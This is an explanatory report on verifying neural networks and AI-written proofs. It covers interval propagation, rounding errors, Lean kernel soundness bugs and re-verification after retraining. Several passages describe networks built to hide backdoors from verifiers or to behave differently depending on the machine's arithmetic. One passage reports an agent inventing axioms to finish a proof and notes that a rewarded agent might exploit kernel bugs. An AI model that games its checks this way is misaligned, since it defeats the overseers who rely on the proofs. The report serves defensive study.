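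Engineers can also verify the code that runs a model. Networks run on graphics cards through small, heavily optimised programs called GPU kernels, which are unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. Language models now write many of these programs. In *LARK* (2026), agents prove in Lean that a GPU kernel computes what its standard definition in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, specifies. The proofs rely on a model of the hardware that human experts write and check beforehand. Such a proof helps connect the formula that a verifier analyses to the program that people run, but it doesn't show that the network gives good answers.

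An engineer can prove once that a verification algorithm such as interval propagation is sound for every network. The proof is by induction over the layers. If a layer's inputs lie within their limits, its weighted sums lie within the limits computed from them. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to those limits gives valid limits on the layer's outputs.

The resulting theorem is that whenever the algorithm returns "proved", no input in the box violates the property. The theorem doesn't make the bounds tighter. It also applies to the algorithm as written in Lean, whereas the competitive verifiers are large programs for graphics cards that change every year. For those, it would probably take less work to use CompCert's approach, in which the verifier stays unproved but outputs its cases and the multipliers behind each bound, and only the program that checks them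 is proved.

An engineer could write an ACAS Xu network's weights into a theorem as constants, as the theorem about the toy network does. The network's definition would contain about 13,000 numbers. Each stored weight is exactly an integer divided by a power of two, so it can be entered in Lean without rounding. Property 3's input ranges would become the theorem's conditions, and its requirement on the scores would become the conclusion.

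The practical way to produce that proof is to prove an interval algorithm sound and have Lean run it on this network, rather than write the proof line by line. If cutting each input range into ten slices made the bounds tight enough, the algorithm would have to check 100,000 cells, using about 2.6 billion multiplications of exact fractions. That is a lot for Lean's kernel, which evaluates slowly. Lean can instead run the calculation as compiled code, as Ho and colleagues do for some of their proofs, but this requires trusting the compiler too.

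A theorem like this looks feasible for networks of that size, but it adds little to what can be verified, because the proof assistant has to do the same arithmetic as the network verifier and does it more slowly. The engineer gains a smaller program to trust and a result that can be combined with others. A single theorem can combine a one-step property of the network, a model of how the aircraft moves and an induction over time, with no unchecked steps between separate tools.

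### Why cheap proofs do not settle large networks

All the successes of 2026 built on existing work. Ho and colleagues copied published cryptographic standards into Lean, line by line where they could. Wang and colleagues had CompCert's definitions to work from, and Signal's designers had documented what the protocol should guarantee. In a passage that Tom's Hardware quotes, DeepMind's researchers report that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and that even with that help, most of their effort went into specifications.

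No existing standard specifies the rule that an agent must not delete files without permission. An AI system could write a formal definition of "permission" in seconds and then prove that some program respects it, but the proof would be no evidence that the definition is right. The Indian Express reports that Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind warned against having AI generate both the goals and the proofs.

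Mistakes of this kind already get through in code that is far easier to specify. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved. An encoder was correct for only one set of parameters, and a transposed key derivation satisfied every proof obligation.

A large network might also have no short proof, even for a property that someone can state. Programmers generally have a reason to think that their code works, and they can prove it by spelling that reason out, which is why 14 or 27 lines of proof per line of code can be enough. Nobody chose a trained network's weights for such a reason. The network may keep an invariant only because millions of small contributions happen to balance on every input, and then there may be no proof much shorter than a check of every case. In that situation, an AI system that finds short proofs faster than a person can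 would not make the proof any shorter.

A proof with one line per parameter of a trillion-parameter model would be about 59,000 times as long as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One line per parameter may well be optimistic, considering how much accuracy the compact proofs for one-layer transformers lost as they got shorter. Still, nobody has shown that large trained networks lack short proofs of useful properties, and the worst-case theorems don't settle the question.

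### What the optimists reply

Optimists can point to how quickly the effort of writing proofs has fallen. Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex and now helps run the verification company &Truth, told Metz that the methods that settled open conjectures in mathematics can be applied to software. If millions of lines of proof take only weeks, a long proof is now feasible. This helps when a proof's length grows in proportion to the network's size. It helps much less when the number of cases can double with each unstable neuron, because a thousandfold reduction in effort then allows for only about ten more of these neurons.

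Specifications also become easier to test when proofs take less work to write, which seems to me the better argument for such proofs in software and perhaps in some agents. Ho and colleagues proved facts that a correct specification should imply, such as that decryption reverses encryption, and DeepMind's reintroduced bugs served a similar purpose. For the file-deleting agent, a developer could collect cases where the right answer is obvious, such as a temporary file the agent created and a photograph it reached through a junction. An AI system could then look for candidate definitions of "permission" that get one of these cases wrong. This would remove bad definitions but wouldn't guarantee that a good one is left.

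Omohundro's answer to the length of proofs is to build systems that are easy to verify rather than try to verify arbitrary ones. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal also uses mechanistic interpretability. If researchers can work out what a network has learned, they can rewrite it as ordinary code and prove properties of that code. For the small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, the rewritten version is one line long and, unlike the networks, always right.

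Nobody has managed this with a language model, and people use language models mostly for tasks whose rules they cannot write down. For those tasks, developers can leave the network unproved and pass its outputs to a proved checker, as CompCert does with its register allocator. They then need to specify only what the checker must block, though a strict specification may also block a good deal of useful work, as with FORGE.

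## Checking the tools and the trusted base

A proof about a network can be correct and still not hold on the machine that runs the network. The tool that produced the proof can also contain a bug.

### Rounding

Most network verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. The machine that runs it usually stores numbers in a 32-bit floating-point format, which keeps 24 binary digits and rounds off the rest. Consider a network with one input and one ReLU:

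f(x) = max(0, x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

In exact arithmetic, f(x) equals x for every x from 0 to 1, so a verifier can prove the invariant "if x is at least 0.5, the output is at least 0.5". But in the 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so the machine rounds x + 16,777,216 back to 16,777,216 and outputs 0 for all these inputs.

The order of the additions also affects the result. Adding 16,777,216, x and −16,777,216 from left to right gives 0, while adding the two large numbers first gives x. The contest's file format for networks, ONNX, does not specify the order, so two machines can run the same file and get different outputs.

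Trained networks rarely contain such large constants. In a weighted sum of 50 terms plus a bias, the rounding error is at most about three millionths of the terms' combined size, so it usually matters only when a score is very close to the limit. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, translated some contest networks into C programs and reran the known counterexamples. They still reproduced a violation for 206 of 208 violated properties.

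### Attacks that exploit rounding

An adversary can look for the rare inputs where rounding makes a proof wrong. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched efficiently for inputs that broke a complete verifier's robustness claims about an already trained network. They also built networks whose architecture and weights made an incomplete verifier return wrong results.

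In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues used rounding errors to hide a backdoor in a network, and a leading complete verifier missed it. Very small changes to the weights defeat this attack, but the researchers expected that others were possible.

A verifier can keep the exact result within its limits by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, which takes little extra computation. For the toy network, however, the exact result is x and the machine returns 0, so limits that are correct for the exact function still miss the actual output. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order or precision of the machine's arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. The sum above can serve as such a detector because it comes to 0 or x depending on the order. Every verifier they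 tested was vulnerable to these networks.

An engineer can guard against this by proving the invariant with a margin larger than any rounding error the machine could make, whatever order it adds in. For property 3, the engineer would prove that some turn score is lower than the score for "clear of conflict" by at least the margin. The verifier has to prove a slightly stronger property and calculate how far errors can grow from layer to layer. For the toy network, the possible error is larger than the output, so this method would correctly fail to certify it.

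### Verifying the program exactly as it runs

Ordinary software verifiers can analyse a network's C code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small programs with known answers, allowing 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory for each program. The programs ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters.

Overall, the average tool gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%. On whole networks, the average share of correct verdicts ranged from 9.8% for the easiest group to zero. It was 3% for control networks from the verification contest, which had two hidden layers of 64 to 256 units, and all the correct verdicts on those networks came from one tool, CBMC, which solved 80 of the 296 problems.

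CBMC also gave 121 wrong verdicts across the benchmark. All were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but do not certify a faulty network. Another tool, PeSCo, reported ten violated properties as safe. ESBMC made no mistakes in the main comparison, but its 2022 and 2023 versions contained a bug that had produced hundreds of wrong answers. Its developers discovered the bug only after Manino and colleagues released the first version of their benchmark.

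Verification is difficult partly because properties that hold in exact arithmetic can fail in floating-point arithmetic. SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic as x grows. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A verifier that relies on SoftSign never decreasing would reach a false conclusion, and one that models every rounding step has far more to compute. Functions such as the exponential add another complication because the C standard leaves their exact results to each implementation.

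### Disagreements over counterexamples

Confirming a counterexample takes only one run, but the result can depend on the machine. In the 2025 contest, Kaulen and colleagues saw some inputs violate a property on the hardware where a tool had found them, but not on the hardware used to check the answers. They had not seen this in earlier contests.

Accepting near-violations also means that contradictory answers can both count as correct, as when one tool proves the property and another finds an input that violates it only within the tolerance. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they recomputed its output with one fixed version of the software on a processor. A tool still got full points if the output missed a violation by at most one ten-thousandth, but such a counterexample could not invalidate another tool's proof.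 These rules make the scoring reproducible, but they don't determine which answer is right for a machine that adds numbers in a different order.

### Finding bugs in verifiers

Some wrong proofs come from ordinary programming errors. In the 2023 contest, the verifier Marabou reported proving every property of a set of vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an outside solver.

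*SoundnessBench* (2024), the benchmark mentioned earlier, can catch such errors without a second verifier. Zhou, Shen and colleagues train a network to give a wrong answer at one secretly chosen point inside the permitted range, and to resist attacks everywhere else. The wrong answer scores only slightly higher than the correct one, because a larger margin would make the point easier to find. They then discard every problem on which a stronger attack succeeds. A verifier that reports a proof for one of the remaining problems must have a bug.

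The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Developers can run it whenever they change their code, but a clean result has limited value. If a verifier produces no false proofs on 206 independent problems, the zero-failure formula puts its false-proof rate below about 1.5% on problems of that kind, at 95% confidence. That bound also assumes that the verifier finished every problem, since a run that times out cannot produce a false proof.

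### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier can also output evidence for each "unsat" answer, so that a much simpler program can check the answer. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). For every case that Marabou rules out, it records multipliers that turn the case's linear conditions into a contradiction. The checker multiplies the conditions by these numbers, adds the results to confirm the contradiction, and checks that the splits cover every case. On ACAS Xu, the method almost always produced proofs, with little extra running time.

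The storage and computation needed grow with the number of cases. In a rough calculation for an ACAS Xu network and a verifier like α,β-CROWN, the evidence for one case includes up to 300 numbers, one for each neuron, which take 2.4 KB. A million cases would take 2.4 GB, and the checker would need about 13 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds or minutes. Checking with exact fractions would be much slower.

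That estimate takes the limits on each neuron's input as given. If the verifier also tightens those limits separately for every case, each limit needs its own list of numbers, and the total could reach 1.4 TB. Using one set of limits for all cases avoids most of that storage, but those limits are looser, so the verifier usually has to check more cases.

The contest's organisers listed mandatory proofs as a long-term goal in both 2025 and 2026. Each verifier needs separate work before it can produce them, and Zhou and colleagues note that the existing method is tied to one verifier. A checked proof still applies to exact arithmetic, so it needs a margin for rounding, as any other proof does. Checking the proof removes the verifier from the trusted base. If engineers prove the checker correct in Lean, they have to trust Lean's kernel.

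### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel accepted. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, also accepted it.

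skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' explanation. Lean lets users define data types that take parameters. When one such type appeared inside another, and none of its fields used a certain parameter, that parameter disappeared from an intermediate definition and the kernel never checked it. A nonsensical expression in that position could produce a proof of False, and any statement follows from False. Nanoda did check that position, but it failed to check a name elsewhere, and the disproof's hidden expression exploited this second error.

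Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix within an hour. Jeremy Chen had separately reported nanoda's own bug, which had a fix a week before the Lean report. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

The Collatz bug was one of several that people found with AI that year. Lean's release notes (2026) credit Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding a different kernel bug, which was fixed on 22 July. Lean's August notes list five definite soundness bugs, including these two. Two of the five also affected people who used comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs. In September, Lean fixed three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with internal models.

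Other proof assistants have had similar problems. AI-assisted searches in 2026 found seven kernel bugs in Rocq, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions earlier soundness bugs in Isabelle.

An engineer who writes an ordinary Lean proof is unlikely to hit the September bugs by accident, because they occur only with a deliberately constructed input. To trigger the Collatz bug, someone had to send a definition straight to the kernel, since Lean's front end catches the error. The danger is greater when an AI system writes the proof and its developers reward it for getting the proof accepted. In Sun and colleagues' work, an agent invented axioms to finish a cryptographic library. Such an agent might also use a kernel bug if it found one.

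### What independent kernels add

A proof that passes two unrelated kernels can be wrong only if both contain a bug that the proof triggers. Running the second kernel costs some computing time but almost no labour, since the kernels already exist. A presentation from Lean in June 2026 listed four: the official one in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself. Three of them appear in the reports on the most serious bugs:

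| Bug in the official system | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (Collatz) | unaffected, but an old version had another bug | affected |
| Cached comparisons whose answers depended on their order | caught both known exploits | not reported |
| Missing check on whether a term is a proposition | affected | believed unaffected |
| Overflow in the runtime's reference counter | unaffected | runs on the same runtime |

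Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its developers had copied that part of the official kernel's design. Two kernels therefore give better protection if they don't share a design. Running nanoda and lean4lean alongside the official kernel would probably have stopped a proof that relied only on the third bug.

Using two kernels protects better against accidental errors than against attacks. If each kernel independently missed one faulty proof in a thousand, both would miss only one in a million. But an attacker can write a single proof that exploits a separate weakness in each kernel, which is how the Collatz disproof worked. Lean's developers therefore recommend that users who check untrusted proofs update both programs.

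The checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after all these fixes. Hindustan Times says that having kernels in different languages is a reason for confidence in such proofs, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

### Errors outside the kernel

The kernel depends on other software. One of Selsam's three bugs was in the runtime, which manages memory while Lean runs. The runtime used a 32-bit counter to record how many parts of a program were using an object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow, corrupt the kernel's data and obtain a proof of False. The same release stopped supporting old versions of GMP, a library for very large whole numbers, because their arithmetic errors could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

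Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes an error in Lean's compiled code. When a program asked for one byte at an enormous position in a piece of text, Lean's logical definition returned nothing, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A proof could use both results to show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and then prove anything. The bug was outside the kernel. The proof used native_decide, a command that accepts the output of compiled code as an axiom, and Lean lists that axiom when a user asks what a theorem depends on.

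An ACAS Xu proof that ran its interval calculation as compiled code, the faster option described earlier, would be exposed to errors of this kind.

### The trusted base of a verified network

Suppose an engineer has proved property 3 for an ACAS Xu network and a separate program has checked the proof. The following parts can still make the guarantee false on the aircraft:

| Part | What can go wrong | What the engineer can do |
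|---|---|---|
| Specification | The inequalities may not express what the users need | Have experts review it and test it on cases with obvious answers |
| Translation of the weights | Export or compression may change the network after the proof | Verify the final file and compare its checksum with the file on the aircraft |
| Arithmetic | Rounding may change which score is lowest | Prove the property with a margin for rounding |
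| Hardware | One flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | Use error-correcting memory and repeat the checksum during operation |
| Compiler | It may reorder additions or produce wrong machine code | Use a verified compiler such as CompCert, and compare outputs on the real device |
| Checker | A bug may let it accept a false proof | Use a second checker with separate code, and keep both up to date |

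## Checking again after the system changes

A proof or a test record applies to one function, and changing a network's weights produces a different function. The toy network computes the absolute value of x, so its output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. If retraining raises one of its output weights from 1 to 1.01, the output can reach 1.01 and the invariant fails. If the invariant allowed outputs up to 1.1, both output weights could rise to 1.1 without violating it.

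Developers change a network's weights when they fine-tune it (train it further on new data), round the weights to save memory, or remove some of them (pruning). A small change in behaviour can do a lot of damage over many steps. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained agents to cross a grid of 16 squares without falling into holes, then retrained them on a grid with the holes in different places. On the original grid, the retrained agents still chose a safe move in 88% of the squares where some move was dangerous, but only 10% of their runs avoided the holes.

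When a system's surroundings change, a proof about a range of inputs stays valid as long as the inputs stay in that range. If the range grows, only the new part needs a proof. For example, an engineer who wants to extend property 3 from 1,800 to 2,000 feet has to prove it only for the added distances. But a failure rate depends on the whole operating distribution, so a new distribution generally requires new tests.

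*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) discusses using a product's service record from one environment when the product moves to another. It quotes a recommendation of a million operating hours and at least two years of experience for the two most demanding safety levels. A million hours without failure shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about three per million hours, but only under conditions similar to those in which the product ran.

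### Reusing the old case tree

A branch-and-bound verifier splits the cases it can't settle, which produces a tree of cases. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes IVAN, a tool that saves this tree and uses it to verify the changed network. In the paper's worked example, the verifier computed nine bounds for the first proof, four of them on cases it then had to split. For the changed network, it starts from the five settled cases and computes only five bounds.

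Skipping the split cases saves at most about half the work, because a tree with n settled cases has n − 1 splits. IVAN therefore also removes splits that barely tightened the bounds, which leaves three bounds to compute in the example. It also favours neurons whose splits helped most the first time.

Reusing an old tree cannot cause a false proof, because its cases cover every combination of on and off neurons in any network with the same layout, and the verifier bounds each case using the new weights. If the tree suits the new network poorly, the verifier has to make more splits.

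The table shows IVAN's speed-up over starting from scratch. Values below 1 mean that IVAN was slower. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights across a whole image.

| Network | Rounded to 16 bits | Rounded to 8 bits | Random changes up to 2% | Up to 5% | Up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
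| Colour pictures, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Colour pictures, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Colour pictures, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Ugare and colleagues report an average speed-up of 2.4 times for image networks and 3.8 times for ACAS Xu. In the best case, the time for one property fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. They note that even the 2% random changes, which affect every weight, alter a network more than compression or fine-tuning usually does. With changes of up to 10%, starting over was faster for four of the five networks. An engineer who doesn't know which method will be faster can run both at once and stop when either finishes, which takes at most about twice the computation of the faster method alone.

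For changes to the last layer only, Ugare and colleagues prove that the old tree is certain to work if

size of the change ≤ margin / (‖c‖ × largest size of the values entering the last layer)

The margin is how far the old bounds were from allowing a violation, and ‖c‖ is the size of the coefficients that the property applies to the outputs. In the toy network with a limit of 1.1, the margin is 0.1 and the other two quantities are 1. The old proof therefore still holds if the squares of the changes to the two output weights add up to at most 0.01.

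These savings are modest, since a single extra unstable neuron can cancel most of a 2.4-fold speed-up.

### Templates and learned conflicts

A verifier can also save work by stopping partway through the network. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, use templates, which are boxes of values at a middle layer that the later layers are known to handle correctly. After a network changes, their tool FANC adjusts the boxes and checks them against the new later layers. For each property, it then computes bounds up to the middle layer and stops there if they fit inside a box. The median speed-up was 1.55x for rounded networks and 1.48x for pruned ones.

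Templates save time only if the bounds fit them often enough. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) examined this for many properties of one unchanged network. If a share ρ of the properties fits a template at layer k of L, templates save at most ρ(L − k)/L of the work, minus the time spent building and comparing them. For example, if a network has seven layers and 60% of properties fit a template after the third, the saving is at most 34% before subtracting that time.

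Using templates at a fixed choice of layers slowed verification on several networks, in the worst cases to 86% of the speed without templates. In the ordinarily trained network for colour pictures, no property fitted a template. Das and colleagues' tool first tries 200 sample properties and skips templates that seem unlikely to speed up verification. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier method.

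Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reuse a different part of the proof. Their verifier records conflicts, which are combinations of on and off neurons for which it has already ruled out a violation. Reusing these conflicts sped up verification by factors of 1.35 when finding how large a change to a picture a network tolerates, and 1.92 when checking Lyapunov certificates for spacecraft docking.

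Conflicts, the combinations a verifier has ruled out, stay valid only for the same weights and an equally strict or narrower specification. After retraining, a ruled-out combination might contain a violation, so reusing the old conflicts could produce a false proof. Even with unchanged weights, they help only if the earlier attempt found a violation or ran out of time, because a finished proof already covers every narrower range. They would help an engineer who finds a counterexample and then tries to prove the property on a smaller range.

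### Certifying a range of weights in advance

An engineer can prove the property once for a range of values for each weight, then keep every update within those ranges instead of verifying each new version. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) does this with interval propagation, which calculates bounds on the model's outputs from the ranges. An optimiser widens the ranges while the bounds still guarantee the required performance. During later training, a program moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest limit. The guarantee then holds whatever data or training method produced the update.

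Computing the bounds takes at most four times as much work as running the network. But the bounds get looser with depth, so the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change. In tests on large pre-trained networks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated only a final layer. They guaranteed average accuracy on earlier tasks, which is subject to sampling error. With 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error margin of 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, far too wide to verify a limit of one failure in ten thousand.

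Anisimov and colleagues used the same technique on the grid, but for an exact invariant. All their agents stayed safe on the original grid and learned to cross the new one. The proof requires a complete list of the situations in which some action is dangerous, which is easy to produce for 16 squares. The proof does not guarantee that the box contains any weights that perform the new task well. Performance on the new task dropped somewhat on a grid of 64 squares.

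### Testing each new version

Unless there is an argument that evidence from earlier versions still applies, each version needs its own 3/ε runs without a violation. If the limit ε is one violation in ten thousand runs, each version needs 30,000 runs.

Old verdicts can be reused wherever the new version's output is identical to the old one's. If a compressed classifier gives the same answers as its predecessor on 99% of 30,000 inputs, the judge has to look at only the other 300, though the engineer still has to run the new version on all 30,000. Reusing verdicts saves little for agents, because their transcripts usually differ from run to run.

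After a failure is fixed, testers can keep the old record or start again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. By the simple counts used earlier, whether this holds depends on when the failure happened. One failure raises the total number of runs required to 47,400, so keeping the record requires more new tests than starting again only if the failure came within the first 17,400 runs. Assuming that the fix changed nothing is also not cautious enough if it made the system worse, as retraining did on the grid.

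All these counts assume the developer did not use the test inputs to improve the system. Suppose a network fails on 1% of inputs, or about 300 of the 30,000 in a test set. A developer who corrects only those 300 answers gets a perfect score, but the failure rate on new inputs is still about 1%. Trying many versions and keeping the one with the best score has a similar but usually weaker effect.

Hiding individual results from developers limits the damage from reusing a test set. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) calculates how strict each test must be if H versions share one test set and the acceptable overall chance of error is δ. If developers learn nothing from the results, the test of each version can have a chance of error of δ/H. If they learn only whether each version passed, the results can form 2ᴴ different sequences, so the chance of error for each version must be δ/2ᴴ.

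*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, a hidden test set that developers can safely query in more detail. When a developer requests the average of some measure, such as accuracy, an algorithm called Thresholdout compares the averages on the training set and the hidden set. If they are close, it returns the training average, which reveals very little about the hidden set. Otherwise it returns the hidden average with random noise added, but only a limited number of times. The guarantee holds however the developer uses earlier answers to choose later queries.

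The size of the hidden set grows with 1/τ², where τ is the allowed error. That factor is 10,000 for an error of one percentage point and 100 million for an error of 10⁻⁴. A reusable holdout is therefore practical for tracking accuracy, but not for showing that failures are very rare.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) presents a tool that calculates how many test examples a developer needs and raises an alarm when a test set has been used too often.

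### A budget for twelve releases

Suppose a developer releases a new version every month, and each must be shown to have a failure rate below ε, one in ten thousand, with no failed tests. For 95% confidence per release, 30,000 new inputs a month are enough. But if all twelve versions had a failure rate of exactly ε, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed. Keeping that chance below 5% over the year takes ln(12/0.05)/ε, or about 54,800, new inputs per release. If the developer instead reuses one test set all year and learns only whether each version passed, the set must contain ln(2¹²/0.05)/ε inputs, or about 113,000.

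| Plan | Inputs to collect | Runs in a year |
|---|---|---|
| New set each month, 95% confidence per release | 360,000 | 360,000 |
| New set each month, 95% confidence for the year | 658,000 | 658,000 |
| One set all year, pass or fail only | 113,000 | 1,358,000 |

Reusing the set reduces the number of inputs to about a sixth but doubles the number of runs. This works well for an image classifier, because people have to label each input once and a run takes very little computing. Reuse is a poor choice for an agent whose runs take an hour, because the total computing time rises from 75 machine-years to 155 and the judge has to read every new transcript.

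Good systems are also more likely to fail larger test sets. A version with a tenth of the permitted failure rate passes all 30,000 tests 74% of the time, but passes all 113,000 only 32% of the time.

### Keeping proofs working

Software proofs also need updating when the code changes, and how much work this takes depends on how many other parts the change affects. The 2009 paper on seL4 reports that adjusting the proof took less than a person-week after the team added a system call that combined existing ones. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but interacted with much of the kernel, and updating the proof took about a person-year.

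A proof can also stop working when only the tools change. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), Quentin Ochem describes returning to seven-year-old proofs about memory operations in SPARK, a programming language designed for formal proof. The code was still correct, but the latest prover searched for proofs differently and could no longer complete them. Ochem estimated repairing them by hand would take several days. Given a few high-level hints, an AI agent repaired them in about an hour, then adjusted them so the prover needed less time.

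Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools. This is one case, and a favourable one, because the code already contained its specifications and much of the reasoning behind the proofs, and the prover's output showed the agent exactly which checks failed. A repair is harder if the code's purpose has changed, because someone then has to decide what the new specification should be.

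Retraining a neural network does not affect general theorems, such as the soundness of an interval algorithm or the safety of the shielded car. The engineer only has to run the interval algorithm again on the new weights.

### Weekly updates and systems that learn in use

A small network is easy to verify again after each weekly update. Under the 2026 contest's time limit, checking all 186 ACAS Xu problems from scratch takes at most six hours on one machine, so a weekly schedule doesn't require incremental methods.

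For an agent with hour-long runs, 30,000 tests a week would keep about 180 copies running around the clock. If people judged the transcripts at ten minutes each, the work would take 125 people working full time. A developer who can't afford this has to release less often, accept a higher limit or rely on an argument that the old evidence still applies. An agent's behavior can also change without new weights, because it depends on the agent's instructions, tools and stored memories.

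A system that learns after every run never stays the same long enough to test. An engineer could treat the starting weights and the learning procedure as the system, and count one whole deployment as one test. Showing a failure rate below one in ten thousand deployments would take 30,000 deployments, which is feasible only in a fast and accurate simulation. Engineers usually collect the new data instead, train a separate copy on it, and test that copy before release.

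Certified weight ranges would allow learning to continue without a check after each update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point to guidelines from the US Food and Drug Administration that allow planned updates to medical devices if the manufacturer can show in advance that the updates are safe. So far, certifying weight ranges works mainly for small networks or final layers.

A shield or an action monitor can stay in place while the network behind it learns, but an engineer has to revise it when the environment or the available actions change. For example, before the file-handling agent gets access to a cloud provider, the engineer has to add rules for that provider's commands to the monitor.
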